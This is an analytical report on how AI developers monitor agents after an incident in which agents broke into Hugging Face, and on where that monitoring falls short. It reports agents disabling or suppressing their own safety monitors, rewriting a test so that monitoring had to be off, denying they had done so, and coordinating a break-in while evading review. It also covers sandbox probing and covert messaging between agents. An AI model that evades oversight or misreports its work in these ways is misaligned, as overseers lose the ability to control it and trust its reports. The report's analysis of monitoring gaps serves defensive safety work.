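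A monitor would probably have caught something. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about the message board, about cheating and about whether the attack was allowed. OpenAI also ran the reviewer from its coding product over some of the records, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

But the replay was OpenAI's own test, on an incident it had spent weeks studying. OpenAI says that in its reviews of past activity it used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor with those improvements should do well on this incident, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar one. No outsider has confirmed the claim in a published review. METR's investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

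Seeing the agents' reasoning could also have made the monitor less likely to flag their actions. According to Diario TI, METR found that in an incident with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the model's actions when it could not see the chain of thought and only about 1 per cent when it could. A model's explanation of why its action is acceptable may lead the monitor to accept the action too. The Hugging Face agents also produced such explanations. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as authorisation.

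The replay also ends with the alert. Someone would then have had to understand it and stop the run, and nobody did that on 27 June. Under the rules OpenAI adopted after the incident, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. That rule would make a different outcome more likely, but a replay can't test whether staff would follow it, especially if the alert arrived among dozens of false ones.

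The timing of an alert would also have mattered. The agents first extracted Hugging Face's credentials on a Friday evening in California, so an alert 30 hours earlier would have arrived on Thursday afternoon, when people were at work. In October, alerts from outside frontier training reached people only in working hours unless they had the highest severity rating. If a lower-rated alert had come late on a Friday night, a break-in 30 hours later would have started early on Sunday, but people might not have received the alert until Monday.

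### Activity outside the monitors' reach

Nobody had enrolled the ExploitGym runs in monitoring, so they went unwatched. OpenAI now requires monitoring the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and evaluation with tools. For models in Astra's class, it requires this whenever they use tools. A capability threshold is a sensible way to allocate limited computing power, but somebody has to judge correctly whether each experimental model meets it, sometimes before anyone has tested the model thoroughly.

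Enrolment fails more safely if work without a monitor can't run. Under the old arrangement, forgetting to enrol an evaluation had no visible effect. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans something close to the safer default. It intends to require a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement. A researcher who forgot to enrol an evaluation would then notice, because the evaluation would stop.

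Anthropic says most of its high-risk internal use happens where its monitors operate, but it publishes no percentage. METR's October review found areas with reduced coverage.

Sampling leaves a different kind of gap, because the monitor reads only a small part of the activity eligible for review. Anthropic reviews 0.2 per cent of sessions, or one in 500, for some of its traffic, including the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models broke into three organisations. If each break-in had occupied a single session, the sample would have had about a 0.6 per cent chance of including any of the three (1 − 0.998³). A given kind of misconduct would have to occur in about 350 sessions for the sample to have an even chance of including at least one of them.

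A small sample can measure agents' common behaviors. But someone needs to look into a break-in even if it happens only once, so a small sample is a poor way to monitor cybersecurity evaluations with internet access.

### Work that agents start

Agents increasingly write and launch software that runs other agents. A company may monitor the launching agent but not the agents it launches. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cases in which one of its agents had started a new deployment with monitoring turned off. It also disclosed that two agents had weakened monitoring during ordinary engineering work. The dates of these two cases come from Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, and most of the details come from Help Net Security.

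On 3 October, a researcher asked an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from feedback that employees had left in Slack, and told it not to post messages there during the search. The system the agent was building included a misalignment monitor that could alert people. The agent first decided that the ban didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and its subagent agreed, warning against silencing them. The agent then changed its mind and had the subagent suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings but no longer alerted anyone. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages.

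On 6 October, an agent running GPT-6 Astra was moving a program to a new setup. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. The Astra agent softened this to monitoring "as appropriate" when it passed the job to a subagent, and both then took the phrase as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced a test that checked that monitoring was on with one that required it to be off. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

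In the first case, activity was still eligible for review and a monitor read it, but nobody could act on the findings. In the second, the new program was no longer eligible for review. Neither case received the severity rating that pages OpenAI's security team at once, and nothing stopped either run automatically. Engadget notes that neither led to a break-in at another company.

The cases leave the agents' purpose uncertain. An agent that reads "send no messages" too literally might silence an alert without caring whether anyone is watching. That explanation is less convincing for an agent that had already worked out why the rule didn't apply. The false answer on 6 October is harder to explain as a misreading, though an agent that had lost track of what its subagent did could have given it sincerely. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It plans to run paired evaluations, do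 repeated runs from the same point in each session, and examine the models' activations. The aim is to distinguish a failure to understand why monitoring matters from a specific tendency to evade it.

A company can close this gap in monitoring without first knowing what the agent intended. If the platform that starts each job attaches the monitor, and agents have no permission to change it, new jobs will be monitored. In the cases OpenAI disclosed, the agents' own code determined whether the monitor ran. OpenAI has said it is working on enforcing the monitoring requirement. Its new instructions to Auto-Review, the AI model that checks its coding agents' actions, are a weaker protection because that model can make mistakes.

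In March 2026 David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring, found that a bug was leaving calls to subagents unreviewed. Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. No agent had done anything to escape review, and reading the parent agents' transcripts would not have revealed the bug.

### Late reviews and unanswered alerts

The monitoring OpenAI had in March might not have prevented the break-in even if it had covered the ExploitGym runs. Tarre reported that the system reviewed sessions only after they had ended. METR found that all the agents it identified as central coordinators of the attack had finished by the morning of 12 July, when the attack was already well under way. Their transcripts would have reached the monitor too late. Agents that finished sooner might have set off an alert, since many were already writing about the message board on 8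 and 9 July.

OpenAI's later system had a similar weakness, because an agent could postpone its review by continuing to work. Such a long job counts as eligible, and a company that checks its figures a week later may find that a monitor did read it. The company can see the delay only if it also records how old each action was when the monitor read it.

Alerts can also arrive on time when nobody is there to read them. The cases of 3 and 6 October involved OpenAI's internal coding agents, for which paging was off. A company can hire more reviewers to respond faster, or it can page people only for the worst cases. OpenAI has mostly relied on selective paging, so its response depends heavily on whether the first assessment of severity is right.

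### Patterns across agents

Some of the roughly 700 attackers looked suspicious individually, so Chetan Arora's remark that none did is too strong. In METR's transcripts, some agents exclaimed that they had found a shared message board, and others stated that they were attacking an outside company. A monitor reading almost any of the coordinators' transcripts should have found cause for alarm.

Some agents' actions would look harmless in isolation. On 11 July, one run read four files from a public dataset on Hugging Face. Other agents had put stolen information in those files, but the agents reading them never touched the compromised servers themselves, according to OpenAI's technical report. To a monitor without the files' history, this would look like an agent downloading public data. On 19 July, agents running a different model found tools and key material that earlier agents had left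 behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the shared service. Their transcripts would show how they used the tools and key material, but not how these had got there.

Reading each agent's transcript separately also hides how the group was organised. One agent handed out about a tenth of the assignments on the message board during the periods when it was active, and the agents it chose often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this one. Knowing this would have helped someone trying to slow the attack, but they could have learned it only by combining the message board with many transcripts.

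A company can look for such groups by recording which agents use the same files, accounts or services. This can work even if no agent mentions the others. On 5 July, responders saw signs of this kind, including accounts and storage areas that nobody at OpenAI had created. They took these as evidence of a compromised service and repaired it. They did not connect the signs to the agents' messages, which other OpenAI staff had already seen.

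### An outside estimate of OpenAI's coverage

METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026, in a pilot separate from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to CNA, they estimated that monitors were meant to cover about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents, counting only agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or an equally or more capable model. The other 6 to 25 per cent was ineligible. These figures describe the system on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the pilot.

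Diario TI reports that, between May and July, about 10 per cent of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed. If the same fraction of all traffic eligible for monitoring went unreviewed, which nobody has shown, OpenAI's coverage was between about 68 and 85 per cent. The researchers also found that agents could, in principle, have avoided monitoring.

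OpenAI replied that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this when they published in October. The fixes may well work, but so far the only evidence for them is OpenAI's own statement.

The terms of the pilot review limit what others can learn from it. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some of its technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed. They said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a monitoring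 system's weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. Stating how much OpenAI removed and whether this affected the conclusions would carry little of that risk. METR was able to publish such a statement with its report on the Hugging Face attack.

Even so, this is the best available evidence about coverage at any AI company. The estimate comes from people who could inspect the system, and it includes a range. None of the comparable published figures for Anthropic covers all of its internal use, and Diario TI found no published outside review of Google DeepMind's monitoring.

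### What the developer cannot see

Everything above concerns activity on a developer's own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it as an agent, and the developer receives no record. The person running the agent can monitor it, but if that person is misusing it, nobody else has the transcript. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities of the Hugging Face agents soon. For the open models, the websites and services that agents visit may hold the only independent records.

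When a customer uses a developer's model over the internet, the developer sees only part of what the agent does. If a bank runs an agent on its own servers, the developer learns what a command did only from the output that comes back, and the bank may remove some of that output first. The bank owns the logs but may receive only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Privacy terms can limit monitoring further. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will keep none of their data once the model has answered. An automatic monitor can still read the text as it passes through, but nobody can go back to it later, when a better monitor exists or a victim comes forward. OpenAI found the breach of Australia's Medicare portal by searching old runs weeks after the event, which would have been impossible if it had deleted them. Customers have strong reasons to want deletion, since the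 text may contain medical files or trade secrets. One compromise is to keep only the sessions that a monitor has flagged, but then any sessions the monitor missed are lost.

Records of one event can also be split between companies, as happened in July. Hugging Face knew by 13 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI held transcripts in which the agents described doing it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. The companies made the connection on 20 July, after OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. If the agents had labelled their requests with the name of the company running them, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day. But agents trying to avoid restrictions may not keep such a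 label, and in this attack they used other people's accounts.

### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these records. Its logging and oversight duties apply to *high-risk* AI systems, which include those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices.

Article 12 requires such a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk and monitor the system once it is in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent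 to the police in Philadelphia took 72 days to surface, so six months would have been long enough to find it.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these articles sets a required recall, a response time or a share of the logs that someone must read.

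The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

An agent that repairs refund software would not usually count as high-risk, so these articles would not require the ticket company to log it. Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but don't prescribe logs of this kind. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the logging articles would probably not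 have covered its evaluation even if they had been in force.

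## Whether existing tools are enough

Most of the tools for keeping logs of the kind the AI Act describes are already on the market. Some engineers conclude that companies should use what they have, and that nobody needs to invent anything. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Every consequential action an agent takes passes through a channel that someone can log.
2. Existing tools can log it.
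3. People or programs can read the logs in time to prevent harm.
4. Reading the logs shows which task the agent is pursuing.
5. Companies can extend this to nearly all agent activity.

If all five are true, companies only need to deploy the existing tools more widely. If any one is false, wider deployment would still help, but companies would have to close the remaining gap in some other way.

Simon Willison, a technology blogger who has followed this year's agent incidents, comes close to this position. According to Inc. Russia, he prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis to AI monitors, because a malicious model might suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it. He also thinks that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic monitored its network carefully enough. Avery Pennarun, the head of Tailscale, which sells software for private networks, thinks agents pose no fundamentally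 new security problem. He would apply the same principles to them as to ordinary users' network access. Srikumar and Nguyen, who deny that mature infrastructure exists, object mainly to the claims about reading the logs and about coverage.

### What the logs can capture

An agent needs new output from its model for every step it chooses, so a company can check every agent at the inference engine, the software that runs the model. OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, does this for research. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job gets an identifier when it starts. Whenever the job needs model output, the inference engine checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. OpenAI put the check there because researchers keep changing the code of individual jobs, while the inference engine has only a few, uniform routes through it. An agent that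 rewrote its own job's code would still need the engine for its next step.

This is good support for the first premise, but some effects of an agent's actions never pass through the engine. A program that an agent has started can keep running without the model, and then only process and network logs will record what it does. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the models that test OpenAI's training environment for weaknesses found that isolated agents could exchange messages through side effects of the hardware they shared. A network log wouldn't contain those messages. OpenAI has since added checks for attempts to collaborate. The premise is therefore more likely to hold for actions on the outside world than for communication between agents, which played a large part in the Hugging Face incident.

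The second premise, that existing tools can do the logging, is the easiest to defend. Willison's complaint depends on it, since a company can only be careless with tools it could have used properly. The main difficulty is that a log can be falsified, as some of the agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were, or incomplete. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that some major findings about the attack emerged only after OpenAI gave the investigators more complete data, so an incomplete log can mislead even if every entry is true.

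Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new customers' identities, pull their credit histories and flag compliance risks. They argue that keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would become impractical, so the bank should log selectively. The bank would then have to decide in advance which details will matter. It might well omit reasoning text because it is bulky, yet that text was the best evidence of what the Hugging Face agents were trying to do. Srikumar and Nguyen would keep more detail for high-stakes work, which makes losing important evidence less likely as long as the bank has rated the risk correctly.

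### Whether anyone reads them in time

Live review now takes much less computing power than it did. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's output for policy violations, once added 23 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model. Anthropic cut this to about 1 per cent by reviewing the traffic in layers. The saving may be smaller for agents, because a long agent session is harder to judge than a single answer.

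Companies can also respond faster. OpenAI says Control Room prevents further model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The published accounts of the September escape didn't include how long this step took, but in a similar case today that limit would apply. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay, which comes from a cache that lets the system avoid checking each request afresh. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could still make seven more in 35 seconds.

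Most of the delay in stopping an agent usually comes before anyone decides to stop it. Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal Meta agent exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone noticed. Being able to stop the agent within 35 seconds would have made little difference if nobody knew it needed stopping. Agents are also taking more actions that need checking beforehand. Among the tools agents use, the share that directly edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026.

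The third premise therefore holds when the harm develops slowly and someone is on duty. However good the logs are, a fast, irreversible action will get through if no blocking check covers actions of that kind.

### Whether the logs reveal the task

Agents often write down what they are doing. According to Inc. Russia, the head of Embroidery, which makes monitoring systems, calls a model's reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble and compares it to malware that announces itself as malware. The comparison fits the Hugging Face agents, some of which wrote out plans to manipulate evidence. It fits GPT-6 Astra less well, because Astra's written reasoning is less revealing than its predecessor's.

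OpenAI, which has the most extensive published monitoring system, evidently doesn't assume that today's tools will keep working. It now says that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. In a proposal reported on 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. To go past the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria that focus on whether people can monitor its models.

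Advocates of reading models' internal states think outward behaviour is too weak a basis for monitoring. According to Inc. Russia, the argument for Goodfire's activation probes is that their signal is harder to fake than behaviour. That is plausible, since a model that can choose its words has no obvious way to choose its activations, but it does not establish the probes' detection rate.

Checking network logs, as Willison prefers, avoids part of the problem. If an agent preparing a sales report is allowed to contact only the company's database, a connection to a file-sharing site is a violation whatever the reason.

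This works when the company can express its limits as lists of addresses, accounts or files, but not when permitted and forbidden actions use the same connection. An agent allowed to contribute code on GitHub can submit a useful fix or malicious code, and the two may look alike in a network log. In the AI Security Institute's incident, staff had to read transcripts to learn what the agents had done there.

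Someone has to read the transcripts, and in the Hugging Face case METR could read them only with the help of AI. Willison is right that a monitored model may try to deceive its monitor, which is a good reason to compare the AI monitor's conclusions with network logs. But logs can't replace the monitor where agents have broad permissions.

The claim that logs reveal an agent's task is currently the weakest of the five. It holds for agents that write out their plans, but nobody has shown that it holds for capable agents that don't. Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI may soon provide independent evidence on this. According to thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't have a finding removed just because it is unfavourable.

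### Whether coverage can be nearly complete

Control Room is also the strongest support for the last premise. OpenAI now requires the safety case it had been planning for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests, so the research stops instead of continuing unchecked. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside the system.

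But permission to run doesn't guarantee review, because a job can have a valid identifier while its monitor is faulty or far behind. OpenAI's description is also the only evidence so far. METR will assess the company's monitoring again, focusing on its largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Some researchers doubt that the outside assessors will see enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. These limits matter for coverage because an employee may know about an unmonitored project that isn't on any list given to the assessors. OpenAI replies that assessors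 can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that each company monitor its agents according to risk, so that an agent checking loan applications gets much closer attention than one summarising meeting notes. They neither expect nor recommend uniform coverage across companies. They write that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors.

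Srikumar and Nguyen also want a shared format for traces, listing which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. A bank could then combine its suppliers' records without converting each one. Agreeing on a format takes coordination across the industry but no scientific discovery, so this is compatible with Willison's case. He is thinking mainly of AI companies, which own the machines their agents run on, whereas Srikumar and Nguyen are thinking of banks and hospitals, which don't hold all the records of their own agents' work.

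### Confining agents instead of watching them

Another response is to make dangerous actions impossible, which reduces the need to detect them. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access, and repeated the policy on 18 November. The company wrote that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access", given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. OpenAI was already monitoring this training closely, so the decision amounts to a judgement that monitoring alone was not enough.

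The models now practise on what OpenAI calls an offline world, a large store of saved web pages that they can search and browse without contacting a real site. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's standard that the boundary must hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it". OpenAI had also removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The Hugging Face agents had used such a service as their message board.

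Monitoring is much easier when agents are confined and may make no outside connections. A single connection is then reason enough to stop the job, so a monitor doesn't have to pick out the few bad ones or work out their purpose first. OpenAI now stops work automatically when its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

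That rule also shows why confinement doesn't replace monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that constraints depend on a company's ability to predict failures, and that monitoring is for the failures it can't predict. The September escape supports their argument, since OpenAI learned of the gap in its restrictions from a monitor's alert. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models.

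OpenAI's tests of the new boundary support the same conclusion. Its red-team agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to break out of virtual machines, the simulated computers meant to isolate each agent. According to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), they found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This doesn't rule out routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have noticed. The result is evidence for confinement and monitoring together, but it doesn't show how well either would work alone.

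Confinement is expensive too. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at them around the world, and questioned whether the extra security would be worth it. His objection applies only partly to OpenAI's approach, which relies on sandboxes and network boundaries and doesn't require staff to move. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer in the same article said sandboxing is harder than outsiders think, but tractable.

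The larger limit is that useful agents eventually have to leave confinement. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in training may not have completed their safety training, and that research settings differ from those in which customers use released models. Once OpenAI's employees start using a model, it can reach more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal systems. OpenAI says it then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level safeguards and real-time monitoring. For most commercial work, a company can narrow an agent's access but not remove it. An agent can't book a flight, for example, without contacting an airline.

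### What computer security took decades to build

Srikumar and Nguyen treat cybersecurity as a warning, because that industry had decades to develop its tools and standards. Pennarun thinks the same history produced methods that are ready to use. Both readings have some merit.

In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed software that would compare users' logged activity with their normal behaviour and flag differences. Many later systems for detecting intruders built on this idea. In the 1990s the network company Cisco introduced NetFlow, which summarises traffic as a list of connections with their times and sizes. This let network teams follow traffic that was too large to store, and sampling reduced the load further. Endpoint monitoring, which became a distinct kind of commercial product only in the 2010s, records programs and files on individual computers that network logs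 can't capture.

Companies can use all of this for agents immediately, so the history gives little reason to expect another wait that long. But false alarms still overwhelm security teams, even though they rank alerts by severity and investigate the worst first. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss important ones, and 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Alerts about agents may be even harder to review. If the bank's agent turns down a customer, the reviewer needs to understand banking as well as computers to judge whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

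Agents also differ from the people these methods were built to catch. An intruder has no right to be on the network, so finding one there is enough to show a problem. An agent has permission to be there, which makes it more like an employee, as Pennarun suggests. But an employee has years of habits to compare against, so it stands out when a payroll clerk starts opening source code at three in the morning. An agent may repair software at ten o'clock and analyse ticket sales at eleven, so a departure from its past behaviour means little. The monitor has to compare the agent's activity with its current assignment, which conventional tools don't read.

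Access controls designed for employees may also be too loose for agents. An employee who finds a folder locked will usually ask for access or give up, partly from fatigue and partly for fear of losing their job. OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox. A company that gives an agent an ordinary employee account is relying on restraint the agent may not have, and the company may be running hundreds of copies at once. Pennarun's principles still apply, but the company has to make the permissions narrower and test them more thoroughly.

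In some respects agents are easier to investigate than employees. A company can record an agent's reasoning, pause it in the middle of a job, and run it again from the same point with one instruction changed. If the company developed the model, it can also read the activations. A security team can't do any of this with an employee. The methods that use this extra evidence are the newest, and this is the area where inventing new tools, as opposed to deploying existing ones, can add the most.

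### Monitoring products and the evidence for them

Inc. Russia reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator has funded 106 companies connected with agent monitoring, and that Braintrust, LangChain and Judgment Labs have raised hundreds of millions of dollars. This investment is evidence of demand, but not of how much misconduct the products catch.

Watcher, from Apollo Research, is one of the more fully documented products. Apollo introduced it in February 2026 in a joint launch with Pennarun's company (*Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026), so Pennarun has a commercial interest in agent monitoring. Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a newer version that checks a coding agent's actions before they run. This version works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and can connect to other agents.

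Watcher first applies simple rules, such as approving actions that only read information. These rules settle 55 per cent of all actions in Apollo's own traffic. A fast, cheap AI model then examines the rest and passes about 6 per cent of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. In day-to-day use, Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000, either automatically or by referring it to the user.

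The AI models rate each action from 1 (entirely harmless) to 10 (catastrophic). Apollo defines severity as the loss of control that an action causes or reveals, so an action can score highly for what it suggests about the agent even if it has done no damage yet. For example, an agent that gives itself full control of a machine that its task doesn't require has harmed nothing so far, but the user has good reason to stop it. Apollo expects failures of this kind to become more important as agents work for longer. The rating also depends on whether the user authorised the action, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.

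To test Watcher, Apollo inserted failures of chosen severity into real sessions, which gave 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions. The default version caught 92.9 per cent of the actions rated 8 to 10 for severity, including all those rated 9 or 10, and blocked none of those rated 1 to 3. Apollo estimates that this version adds 3 to 5 per cent to the cost of running the agent and 6 to 8 per cent to the time. A cheaper version caught 88.4 per cent and added 1 to 3 per cent to the cost, but slowed the agent slightly more.

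These results suggest that a company can afford to have AI review actions before they run. They are weaker evidence of how much Watcher would catch in practice. The headline figures omit actions rated 4 to 7, which include the cases hardest for a reviewer to judge, such as an agent opening a file of passwords it doesn't need, which Apollo rates 5. Apollo also designed the failures, the severity scale and the monitor, so all three reflect the same idea of what is dangerous. Griffin and colleagues' results suggest that Watcher might miss many more failures if someone else generated them.

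Apollo also does not say how many of the blocks in daily use are justified. At a company whose agents make a million tool calls a day, blocking one call in 1,000 would cause 1,000 interruptions a day, many of them perhaps needless.

All of these figures are Apollo's own. Outside tests are possible. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes one, a July 2026 pilot in which Apollo red-teamed auto mode, Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code. A buyer of Watcher would want a similar test from someone who doesn't sell monitors. Goodfire's Silico needs one too, because most of the published evidence for its probes comes from Goodfire.

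### Which techniques are ready

The table sorts techniques by how well the evidence supports relying on them now. "Unproven at scale" means that companies can use a technique, or already do, but nobody has independently shown how much misconduct it catches in large volumes of real work.

| Technique | Readiness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Network, process and access logs | Usable now | Security teams have used them for years, and they don't depend on what the agent writes |
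| Traces of model and tool calls | Usable now within one company | Several products collect them, but the common format is still changing |
| Fixed rules that block listed actions | Usable now | They take milliseconds and don't need to infer a purpose, but they miss anything not on the list |
| Confinement, with an alert on any outside connection | Usable now for training and many tests | One connection is enough to justify a stop, but most commercial agents need some outside access |
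| AI review of finished transcripts | Usable but unproven at scale | It finds much staged misconduct, but its recall on rare, real cases is unknown |
| AI review of actions before they run | Usable but unproven at scale | The cost is manageable, but the published detection rates come mainly from the makers |
| Activation probes | Usable but unproven at scale | They need little computing power, but independent tests on ordinary agent work are lacking |
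| Automatic matching of transcripts with telemetry | Usable but unproven at scale | It works on one machine and OpenAI uses a form of it, but there is no published error rate |
| A central stop for all of a company's agents | Usable but unproven at scale | OpenAI uses one for research, but only OpenAI has reported how well it works |
| Early warning of misconduct from an unfinished job | Still research | Existing systems predict failure at the task, which an agent can avoid by breaking the rules |
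| Detection of required steps that an agent leaves out | Still research | The best monitor tested found a little over half of them |
| Detection of misconduct that needs little written reasoning | Still research | OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming |
| Live detection of joint activity across companies | Still research | The records are split between companies, and investigators still connect them by hand |
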